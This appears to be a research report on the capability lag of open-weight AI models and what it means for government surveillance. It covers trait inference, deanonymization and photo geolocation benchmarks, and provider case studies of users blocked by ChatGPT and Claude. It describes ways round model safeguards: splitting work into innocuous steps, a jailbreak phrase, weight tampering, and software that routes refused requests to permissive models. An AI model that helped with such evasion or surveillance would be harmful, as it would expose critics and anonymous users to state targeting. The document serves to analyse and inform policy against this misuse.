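Epoch AI first measured the lag with the index in October 2025, averaging it over a period of almost three years. It repeated the measurement for January to May 2026 and found an average gap of eight points. Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking skills, built from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Barry used that index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to place GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

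The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An independent analysis from 2026 split 17 benchmarks into nine public ones, whose questions anyone can read, and eight private ones, whose questions the testers try to keep secret.

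| Estimate | What the researchers tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model on 3 December | 3 months |
| Independent analysis, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Independent analysis, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
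| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Other measurements fall inside this range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete, measured in human working time. Lyptus Research estimates a lag of 5.7 months in hacking, according to The Decoder. Open models trailed by about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

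### Why the numbers differ

The definition of catching up explains a good part of the spread. In its May 2026 estimate of four months, Epoch AI counts an open model as caught up unless the closed model is statistically significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the estimate rises to six months, close to the seven months that an eight-point gap suggests.

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on scores alone Kimi was at least five months behind. But Kimi's score is uncertain, and its range of 148 to 159 also includes the scores of stronger closed models from early 2026. A rule that allows for this uncertainty can match Kimi with one of those later models, which gives a shorter lag. Six months seems the safer estimate for general ability in early 2026, because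 two models can differ in ability even when their scores are too uncertain to show it.

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling behind. The October 2025 average was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, so four months is well within the interval. The average also covers a long period in which the gap varied widely. For a few weeks in the summer of 2024 there was no gap, because Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B rated level with the best closed model.

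The lag also depends on the task, even for a single model. A developer who publishes as yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on an index of general ability. On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as a closed model released four months before it. When AISI had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The lag is probably longer for an agency that wants a model to run an investigation unattended than for one that wants it to sort messages.

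Researchers disagree most about whether the gap is shrinking or growing. On AISI's tests, it has narrowed to 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap moves in cycles. A leading company makes an advance, then the others work out how it was done and catch up. They find that open models take half as long to catch up in each new cycle. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the current cycle. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus on the paper's own tests, and open models took six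 months to match it. The halving is a weak basis for a forecast because it rests on only three cycles and depends on which model is chosen as the start of a cycle.

### What the scores leave out

Developers can tune a model to do well on published tests, for instance by training it on tasks that closely imitate them. Open models trail closed ones by 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, which suggests that open-model developers do this more than closed-model developers. Epoch AI says its own four-month estimate may be too short for the same reason. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they chose, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

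The private figure of eight to ten months may overstate the gap, though. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could inflate closed models' scores. The figure is therefore better read as the upper end of the range than as the true gap. It is still relevant to a surveillance agency because, as with a private test, no developer has trained a model on the agency's files.

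Open-weight models catch up partly through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A developer can put many thousands of questions to a closed model and train its own model to answer in the same way. This does shorten the lag, but the copy may do worse than its scores suggest on problems unlike those in the training set. Distillation also makes the lag depend on access to closed models. A company that refuses surveillance customers but sells to everyone else may still supply the training data for the model those customers use next.

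Closed companies have unreleased models, so the gap between laboratories is larger than comparisons of public models show. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026 and that the public got the resulting Fable model 114 days later, in June. Anthropic gave selected security teams a preview in April. An equally capable open model released at the end of August would come more than six months after training ended but less than three months after the public release. For a customer that the developer refuses, the lag should usually be measured from the public release, because the customer could not have used the model earlier. A government that gets early access under a contract has more to lose from a refusal.

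Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open model with strong abilities of the same kind arrived within five months of the April preview. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. A customer whose request was refused by a closed model would have little trouble getting GLM-5.3 to comply.

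### The hardware to run an open model

The measured lags apply to the largest open models, which few people can run at home. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026). At one byte per parameter, a common compressed format, the weights alone take up 753 gigabytes of memory, while a top gaming card has about 32 gigabytes. The model uses only a few of its parts for each word, which saves computation, but all of them normally have to stay loaded in the server's memory.

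Smaller models are further behind. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by up to a year. A police force that has only ordinary office computers and can't send its files elsewhere could therefore wait about twice as long as the six months suggested above. A national intelligence service can buy servers to run the largest models, and anyone willing to let a hosting company handle the data can rent those models by the hour or by the word.

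### Falling cost

An open model that catches up in ability matters less if it is too expensive to run on everything an agency collects, but that cost is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen about 13-fold a year, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent, a drop of roughly 80-fold a year, which is much steeper than the average.

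*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year, and either rate would make bulk reading cheap. Suppose an agency wants a model to read a million text messages and give each one a topic and a priority. The calculation needs several assumptions:

- Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Each message takes 60 tokens, plus 40 for its share of the instructions.
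- The model replies with 20 tokens per message and writes out no reasoning first.
- The agency pays GLM-5.2's list price from June 2026, which was $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written, with no discounts.
- The 13-fold annual decline continues, and applies to sorting messages as much as to science questions.

The model reads 100 million tokens for $140 and writes 20 million for $88, or $228 in total. The same work would cost about $18 by June 2027 and about $1.35 by June 2028, or $46 and $9 if prices fell five-fold each year. A person spending ten seconds on each message would need about 2,800 hours.

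The assumption about reasoning matters most. If the model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning per message, the 2026 price would rise more than tenfold, to about $2,430, which is still small for a government. The decline in price matters more at a larger scale, because a billion messages would cost $228,000 at the 2026 price and about $17,500 a year later.

A customer refused by a closed developer may not get the full benefit of falling prices, because the cheapest model at a given level of capability is often closed, as Luna was. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that this makes open models less of a threat to the leading companies than they appear. But an agency that moves to an open model seldom pays more than before. When AISI compared tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for the older Claude model it matched.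 DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, against $12.50 for the model it matched. These are the developers' advertised prices, and running the models elsewhere may cost more.

### What could lengthen the lag

Most of the leading open models come from Chinese companies, which depend heavily on American-designed chips. US export controls restrict sales of the best chips to China, but Chinese developers could still rent them in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets these rentals. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

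Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A rough calculation of the effect on the lag assumes that Moonshot is the only source of top open models and that each release is three months behind the closed leader. With a release every six months, the lag would grow from three months to nine before the next release, and would average six. With a release every year, it would grow from three months to fifteen and average nine. Less computing power would probably also make each new model weaker, so it would start further behind.

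The real effect should be smaller if other companies publish models in between, although the rule also affects Moonshot's Chinese competitors. Some chips will also get through. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. The rule won't affect the lag immediately, because companies can still release models they trained before it took effect.

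Tighter control of closed models would also widen the gap. If American companies get better at detecting distillation, or give their strongest models only to selected partners, Chinese developers will have less to copy.

Chinese companies may also decide to publish less. Alibaba already offers some of its stronger models, such as Qwen3-Max, only through a paid service. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed the public release by about two weeks for extra security checks, as KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports. That delay hardly matters to an agency that a closed developer has refused, but it would matter if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights.

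The best open models would then be American. On 3 December, the leading American one was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 days for Kimi. For a US agency that isn't allowed to run Chinese models, the lag is already about six months instead of three.

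## How capable a model surveillance tasks require

The lag between closed and open-weight models matters to an agency only if its task needs a more capable model than any open-weight one yet released. Most of the relevant tests measure how well models guess personal traits from text, link anonymous accounts to real people, or work out where a photograph was taken.

### Guessing personal traits

The best-known test, now mostly of historical interest, is in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They labelled the profiles by hand for eight attributes, including age, sex, income and location, and kept the 1,066 labels they were reasonably certain of. They then asked nine models to infer the same attributes from the comments.

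GPT-4, the best closed model, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time. The largest open-weight model in the test, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, was right 66% of the time, about 20 percentage points less. The 7-billion-parameter version was right 51% of the time.

The models picked up small clues. In one example, GPT-4 placed a commuter in Melbourne because the person mentioned a "hook turn", a manoeuvre particular to that city's roads. When Staab and colleagues removed place names with a commercial anonymising tool, GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right, down from 86%.

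*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models while developing a defence. Without the defence, GPT-4o correctly guessed 71% of personal attributes from synthetic comments and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68%. Among the open models, Qwen 2.5 7B reached 58% and Llama 3.1 8B 57%. Results were similar on SynthPAI, where GPT-4o scored 71% and Llama 3.1 8B 55%. SynthPAI, introduced in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024), contains 7,823 comments by 300 invented people.

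None of these open models has more than 13 billion parameters, so they would fit on a good gaming graphics card. The results show how much performance an agency loses by using ordinary office hardware. The largest open models would probably come closer to GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro is newer than GPT-4o but did no better, which suggests that advances in frontier models have done little to improve performance on this task.

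Whether 57% accuracy is enough depends on what the agency does with the guesses. In a million guesses, Llama 3.1 8B would make about 430,000 mistakes and GPT-4o about 290,000. Neither is reliable enough to justify an arrest, but either could shorten a long list of accounts enough for analysts to check it. Small models are also much better at guessing some attributes than others. Llama 2 13B got 84% of birthplaces and 74% of locations right, but only 36% of ages and 16% of education levels. Its accuracy on location may be enough for a police force that only wants to know which accounts belong to people in its city.

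These tests all used written comments, so the scores may not carry over to phone calls, where people speak in fragments and transcripts contain errors. *SPARC* (2026), which introduces a collection of spoken profiles, describes guessing traits from transcribed speech as previously unexplored.

An agency also has to transcribe the calls, and often translate them. In 2022, OpenAI published the weights of its speech recogniser Whisper, and Meta published those of NLLB, which translates between 200 languages. These models are probably good enough for clear recordings in major languages, because an analyst only needs a transcript accurate enough to search. Newer models probably help more with dialects, slang and languages with little training data. The operator who used Claude to write to Syrians in their own dialect was doing one of these harder tasks.

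### Linking anonymous accounts to people

Knowing that an anonymous critic is a nurse in her forties from Leeds does not identify her. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether models could get from such details to a specific person. They needed accounts whose owners they already knew, so they found users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked the models to match the accounts to the LinkedIn pages.

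The results are reported as precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's matches that are correct. Recall is the share of people with a true match whom the system correctly identifies. A system that answers only when its confidence score is high has high precision and low recall.

In one experiment, an AI agent with web access tried to name 338 Hacker News users. It identified 226 (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each profile cost $1 to $4. The agent did worse with people who revealed less. Of 36 people who had posted in a careers forum on Reddit, it identified nine and got one wrong. Lermen and colleagues warn that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide, so the identification rates may be too high.

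In a second experiment, Lermen and colleagues searched for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their system summarised each account, shortlisted similar ones, and had a language model pick the likeliest match and rate its confidence. They compared this system with a pre-LLM statistical method and with the shortlisting software alone.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
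|---|---|---|
| Older statistical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With a model, low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With a model, high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

On this task, the extra reasoning raises recall by nine percentage points for an agency that accepts only one wrong name in a hundred, but doesn't help an agency that accepts one in ten. Reasoning also helped on the harder task of matching Reddit users across film forums using only their opinions of films, where high effort raised recall at 90% precision from 5.2% to 8.5%. For users who had discussed at least ten of the same films in both places, recall reached 48%.

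Recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. With the model, it was 68% among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000, both at 90% precision. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these results, with N as the number of candidates:

**Recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)**

Each tenfold increase in candidates lowers performance by about nine points, so it would be roughly 45% with a million accounts and 27% with a hundred million. Similarity search alone would fall to 12% at a million and to zero at ten million. These figures extrapolate well beyond the data, but they suggest that a capable model matters more to a national agency searching a whole platform than to an employer searching its own staff.

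In practice, many of the accounts an agency investigates will belong to people who are not in its files at all. Precision then depends on how often the system wrongly names somebody:

**Precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)**

Here π is the share of investigated accounts whose owners are in the files. T is the share of those accounts that the system matches correctly, and M is the share it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of accounts with owners not in the files for which the system still names someone.

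Suppose π is 1%, T is 50%, M is 2% and F is 1%. Precision is then only 33%, so two out of three people named are innocent. If a better model reduced F to 0.1%, precision would rise to 81%, but the system would find no more critics. So a better model may mainly spare the agency false leads, which matters less to a government that doesn't mind questioning the wrong people. Such a search can still be precise when matches are rare, though. When Lermen and colleagues simulated a case where only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system found about 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

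Every language model named in the study is closed, so the results don't show how well an open one would do. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made the final comparisons in the LinkedIn experiment, and open models took about six months to match it on the general tests used by Cloutier and colleagues. Today's best open models can therefore probably reproduce most of the study's results, but this is an inference from general tests.

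### Locating photographs

Researchers have compared open and closed models more directly on locating photographs. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models where pictures were taken, without giving them the metadata. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a smaller comparison of newer models. The 2025 rows below show the best open model and the best closed model from Grainge and colleagues. The 2026 rows compare GPT-5.2 with the open Qwen 3 VL 30B.

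| Photographs | Counted as correct within | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to social media posts, 2025 | 1 km | 61% | 36% |
| From the photo site Flickr, 2025 | 1 km | 19.1% | 8.7% |
| Street views from around the world, 2025 | 100 km | 11.6% | 2.0% |
| From Flickr, 2026 | 10 km | 32.6% | 31.0% |
| EarthWhere collection, 2026 | 10 km | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| A third collection, 2026 | 10 km | 13.5% | 1.4% |

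The scores on pictures like social media posts are high because about 85% of these pictures contain writing, such as a shop sign. In 2025 the best open model was well behind even GPT-4 Turbo, a much older closed model that scored 60% on them. The gap between open and closed models was smaller when they only had to name the country. Hugging Face's open IDEFICS model placed only 5% of the pictures within a kilometre but, averaged over all four collections, named the right country 70% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the best closed model.

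By 2026 the gap had nearly closed on two collections and was still almost tenfold on the third. The comparison may make the open model look better than it is, because Google's closed Gemini 3 Flash scored only 18.5% on the Flickr pictures in the same test. Gemini 3 Flash did much better in *Not Where You Think* (2026), where it placed 26% of images within one kilometre and 58% within 25, though the method and pictures were different. Its typical error was about 9 km, but a few guesses on the wrong continent raised the average to 521 km. *Learning to Wander* (2026) also finds closed models ahead, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place, but describes the gap as narrowing.

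An agency with some engineers can also make up part of the gap with closed models by adapting an open model to the job, without waiting for a better general model. *SpotAgent* (2026) starts from Qwen 2.5 VL 7B and places 14% of a standard set of 3,000 Flickr photographs within a kilometre of where they were taken, compared with the 9% that earlier work reported for the unadapted model. *GeoMetric* (2026) uses an open model with 8 billion parameters and comes first in 15 of 20 comparisons with other specialised methods, including two that call closed models. One of those closed models is the ageing GPT-4V, so this doesn't show that a small open model beats the best current models.

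Small models have more trouble when they must take actions as well as interpret images. *GeoAgent* (2026) tested whether models could work out where they were by moving through street-level imagery. Gemini 3 Flash had a typical error of 5 km, compared with 996 km for the human baseline. Geo-R1, a specialised model with 7 billion parameters, did reasonably well with a fixed set of views but issued invalid commands in 87% of its turns when it had to navigate.

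### How often models refuse

A closed model's greater ability doesn't help an agency if the model refuses the task. Measured refusal rates vary widely, mostly because researchers ask in different ways.

Models seldom refuse to guess personal traits. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that Meta's and OpenAI's models refused none of these requests, while Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, so the model may have been reacting to the subject rather than the profiling. In 2026, Yan and colleagues still wrote that requests to guess personal traits don't trigger refusals.

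Models refuse openly repressive requests more often. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) includes 98 surveillance prompts, chosen to exclude any that could plausibly be innocent. Claude Sonnet 4 fulfilled 6% of the 98, Gemini 2.5 Flash 10% and GPT-4o 16%, while five small open models fulfilled between 22% and 36%. Tampering with the open models' weights removed nearly all their remaining refusals, so those refusals would not stop a determined user.

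In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) tested the free web version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. It gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded requests. Excluding the 11 requests about disinformation raises the rate from 60% to 66%. The model helped with six of seven requests to plan infrastructure such as camera networks, but with only two of seven for automated systems that monitor or score people. When they repeated the 22 failed requests with a standard phrase designed to get around safeguards, eight more succeeded.

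The two studies' results probably differ mainly because Hussain and Vincent included requests that could be ordinary technical work, such as a face recognition system with several cameras. The model had also changed in the meantime. Scoring doesn't explain the difference, since the automatic grader that Pandey and colleagues used also counted 57% of ChatGPT's answers to the plain requests as compliance. Hussain and Vincent chose their prompts to show a range of outputs, so 60% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general.

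In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested how the presentation of a request affects whether models comply. In March 2026 he gave five models 138 authoritarian scenarios, some of them about surveillance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, Grok 4 complied with half, and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%. But all five complied almost every time when Hall asked for routine changes to software whose repressive purpose was obvious from the code. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database. Other AI models graded the responses, and Hall had not yet checked their grades against human judgments, but the contrast is too large for grading errors to explain.

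### Why refusal fails when a job is divided up

Surveillance work is easy to divide into steps that look ordinary. To identify an anonymous critic, an agency might have a model translate some posts, summarise what they reveal about the author, search for similar profiles and rank the results. Translators, market researchers and recruiters make the same requests every day, and the model isn't told why the agency is making them.

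Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking such misuse for this reason. In one experiment, a model did refuse to summarise the comments of 83 Reddit users, but it did so because the content was inappropriate. Tianshi Li had earlier split the work into harmless tasks to get past safeguards, and identified six of 24 scientists from partly redacted interviews. Lermen and colleagues identified nine of 33 from the same collection without splitting the work. Another 22 attempts produced no name. Some of these were refusals, but Lermen and colleagues don't report how many.

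Stricter models would also refuse requests from translators and recruiters. A provider is more likely than the model to detect surveillance, because it can review a whole account and notice that one customer is summarising thousands of strangers' posts. But an agency can avoid detection by splitting the work between two models. It can run the revealing steps, such as matching names against a watch list, on an open model and send only the difficult, innocent-looking steps to a closed one.

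### Which tasks need the newest models

The table sorts tasks by whether older open models, roughly those from 2025 or before, already do them well enough to save analysts' time, with people still checking the results.

| Task | Are older open models adequate? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing location, birthplace or sex from posts | Yes | Measured on Reddit comments and synthetic text |
| Naming the country in a photograph | Yes | Measured |
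| Sorting and summarising messages in major languages | Yes | Inferred |
| Transcribing and translating major languages | Yes | Inferred |
| Transcribing and translating dialects and less common languages | Often not | Inferred |
| Shortlisting accounts that resemble a known person | Probably | Inferred from tests of closed software |
| Naming an account's owner with very few mistakes | Probably not | Benefit of more reasoning measured on closed models; open models' position inferred |
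| Placing a photograph within a kilometre | Partly | Measured, with conflicting results in 2026 |
| Running a long investigation unattended | No | Inferred from tests of hacking and street navigation |

Reading messages in bulk, which takes the most staff time, is mostly among the easier tasks. OpenAI uncovered one monitoring tool whose code referred to a small Llama model, which gives some practical support for this classification. For these tasks, a developer's refusal delays an agency only by the time it needs to install a replacement.

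A refusal can delay the harder tasks longer, though some of them will move into the easier group as open models improve.

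## What blocked users did next, according to AI providers

Much routine surveillance work needs only an older model, so a user who loses access to a closed model should often be able to continue without it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published cases of users who did. But the companies see only what people type on their own platforms, so they usually don't know what users do after they leave.

### How providers find misuse

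Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says leads come from automated detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators review the activity, try to identify who is behind it, and ban the accounts. They share some findings with governments and other companies.

A single request seldom shows whether a user is malicious. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent, such as translating a text, fixing code or building a website. The company therefore looks for patterns in a user's behaviour, such as working hours, language and attempts to hide a location. One group registered for ChatGPT with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Companies also share tips. Anthropic found a Kenyan influence operator on Claude after a tip from OpenAI about someone who had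 returned to ChatGPT.

Some users are much harder for AI providers to detect. Hackers who steal a customer's access key look like that customer. Some services that resell access to models keep no record of what their users type, and Anthropic found a platform for biology researchers using one of these services to hide its requests.

Providers also can't follow an answer once the user has copied it elsewhere. Unlike a propaganda campaign, a police database leaves no public posts for investigators to search for. Providers therefore learn about the later stages of a surveillance project mostly from the user's own words. Google and Microsoft also publish threat reports, but the ones Anthropic cites cover the copying of models and a hacking technique, not surveillance.

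### A monitoring tool built on a small open model

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (February 2025) describes the earliest detailed surveillance case. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Chinese and were active during mainland Chinese office hours. Some were writing sales pitches for a product called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, it collected posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, looked for calls to demonstrate about human rights in China, and passed the results to the Chinese authorities. The users had ChatGPT proofread claims that the findings had reached embassies and intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

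Another account in the group used ChatGPT to debug code that appeared to run the tool. The code most often referred to llama3.1:8b, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, run through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. OpenAI saw no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI's models, and it doesn't know whether anyone used the code.

This suggests that sorting social media posts doesn't require a very capable model. Llama 3.1 8B was already about half a year old, and it is one of the small models that later did fairly well at guessing personal traits. But the code shows only what its developer was willing to try. Ollama makes it easy to swap models, so the small one may have been a stand-in for testing. The sales claims aren't evidence that the tool worked, since vendors have a reason to exaggerate.

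The developer used a stronger model to build the tool than to run it. A ban therefore took away the programming help but left the part that read people's posts. Today's open models could do much of the programming too, so a similar developer would lose less from a ban now than in early 2025.

This developer's code already referred to Llama before OpenAI's ban, so the ban didn't cause the switch. OpenAI's wider restrictions may have influenced the choice, though, because the company doesn't allow access from China, and a vendor selling to Chinese security agencies would want a model that no American company could switch off.

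### Changes of supplier in 2025

The surveillance cases in OpenAI's October 2025 report cover only the planning stage. One user asked ChatGPT for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan six platforms, including TikTok and Reddit, for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another user asked for a proposal for the early-warning system on Uyghur-related travel described earlier. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not establish whether a government used either system.

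Other users asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the answers. OpenAI does not report what any of these users did after it banned them, so these cases do not show how easily they could replace a closed model.

The same report does contain users who worked with several models, though none of them was doing surveillance:

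- OpenAI had disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z" in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation linked to the same actor, this time on Claude.
- A group writing phishing emails asked ChatGPT how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm that it went ahead.
- "Stop News", a Russian influence operation that OpenAI had also disrupted in 2024, came back to ChatGPT. It wrote scripts there for videos that it made with other companies' tools.

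Only the phishing group showed interest in a model with downloadable weights. The A2Z actor used another closed American model, and Stop News returned to the company that had banned it. For users like the latter two, the effective lag depends on how quickly they can open an account rather than on the progress of open models.

### A refusal and the campaign that followed

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes what a user with links to Chinese law enforcement did after ChatGPT refused a request. In mid-October 2025, the user had asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and would soon become prime minister. The request already contained a six-part outline, which included negative comments about her, complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents,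 accusations of far-right sympathies, and anger over American tariffs.

ChatGPT refused, and the user did not reply. At the end of October, the user came back and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered all six elements except Inner Mongolia and listed hashtags that the campaign had launched. OpenAI's investigators searched for one of them and found it in posts from late October on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv.

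The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all, since the operators needed time to create accounts and make cartoons anyway. The user had also written the outline before asking for help, so a person could have finished the plan without AI. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. These apparently weren't made with OpenAI's models, but nobody outside the operation knows whether another model helped with the planning.

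The refused request was for propaganda, so the case is a poor guide to surveillance. An official can write a campaign plan in an afternoon but can't read a million messages by hand, so an agency that loses a model that does this needs another one.

The campaign also failed. Its YouTube videos each got fewer than ten views, most of its posts on X and Pixiv got no reaction, and its most-viewed meme on Pixiv reached 108 views. According to the user, the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Those removals probably protected Takaichi more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

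The user's other status reports, which are more relevant to surveillance, describe police teams using AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, mainly with open-weight models on their own machines. According to one monthly report, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, an open model that detects objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. If it is true, the police were trying open models for tasks that older open models already do adequately. But experimenting with a model doesn't mean using it daily, and the reports don't suggest that the teams chose these models because ChatGPT had refused their requests.

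Chinese operators haven't given up American models either. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes users who reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. One group asked for a concept for a system to automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send risk alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but didn't explain how to collect it. OpenAI says it can't tell why these users preferred an American model.

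Their preference is evidence that open models were not yet a perfect substitute. They would not have needed to evade a ban, or show secret work to a foreign company, if a model running in their office had worked equally well. But the difference may be small. Some of the users may just have been employees who preferred ChatGPT to the official system.

### What users did after Claude refused

Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Sabin that the company had seen users move to open-source models once its safeguards or bans became too much of an obstacle. This is the most direct statement by a provider that blocked users switch models, but Klein gave no numbers and did not say how well the open-source models worked for them.

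Sabin's article then gives the example of Mali, whose government deployed its interception platform locally with other models, though not in reaction to the ban. According to Anthropic, the consultant used Claude to design and program the platform, which ran entirely on the client's own machines with local models. Banning the consultant stopped further design work but did not affect the deployed system. As in the Peer Review case, the user needed the closed model to build the system and an open one to run it.

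Anthropic describes the next step in more detail in several other cases.

| User | What the provider blocked | What the user did next |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian developer of spying software | Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests | Split the work into small tasks over later sessions |
| Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Claude refused to name real people as militants | Had the claims attributed to anonymous sources |
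| Election-manipulation business targeting Malaysia | Claude refused some requests, including one it recognised as political defamation | Negotiated milder wording |
| Staff of Z.ai, copying hacking skills from Claude | Safeguards spoiled the results from Claude Fable | Switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model |
| Platform for biology researchers | Claude refused sensitive requests, and Anthropic banned the accounts | Sent such requests to more permissive models and regained access to Claude within days |

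The first three users stayed with Claude and changed their requests. They gave up little, although the radio operation did not get the accusations it wanted against named people. Z.ai's staff settled for an older model because they judged its safeguards weaker. If a company protects only its newest model, blocked users may therefore switch to its older ones.

The biology platform shows how quickly blocked users can switch to another model. Its developer wrote software that sent a competitor's model any request Claude was likely to refuse. Before releasing an update, the developer ran a test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude. The researchers using the platform did not have to find a new supplier or even notice the switch. A surveillance contractor could build similar software, which would cut the delay caused by a refusal to a few seconds, provided that another model could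 do the task and would not refuse it.

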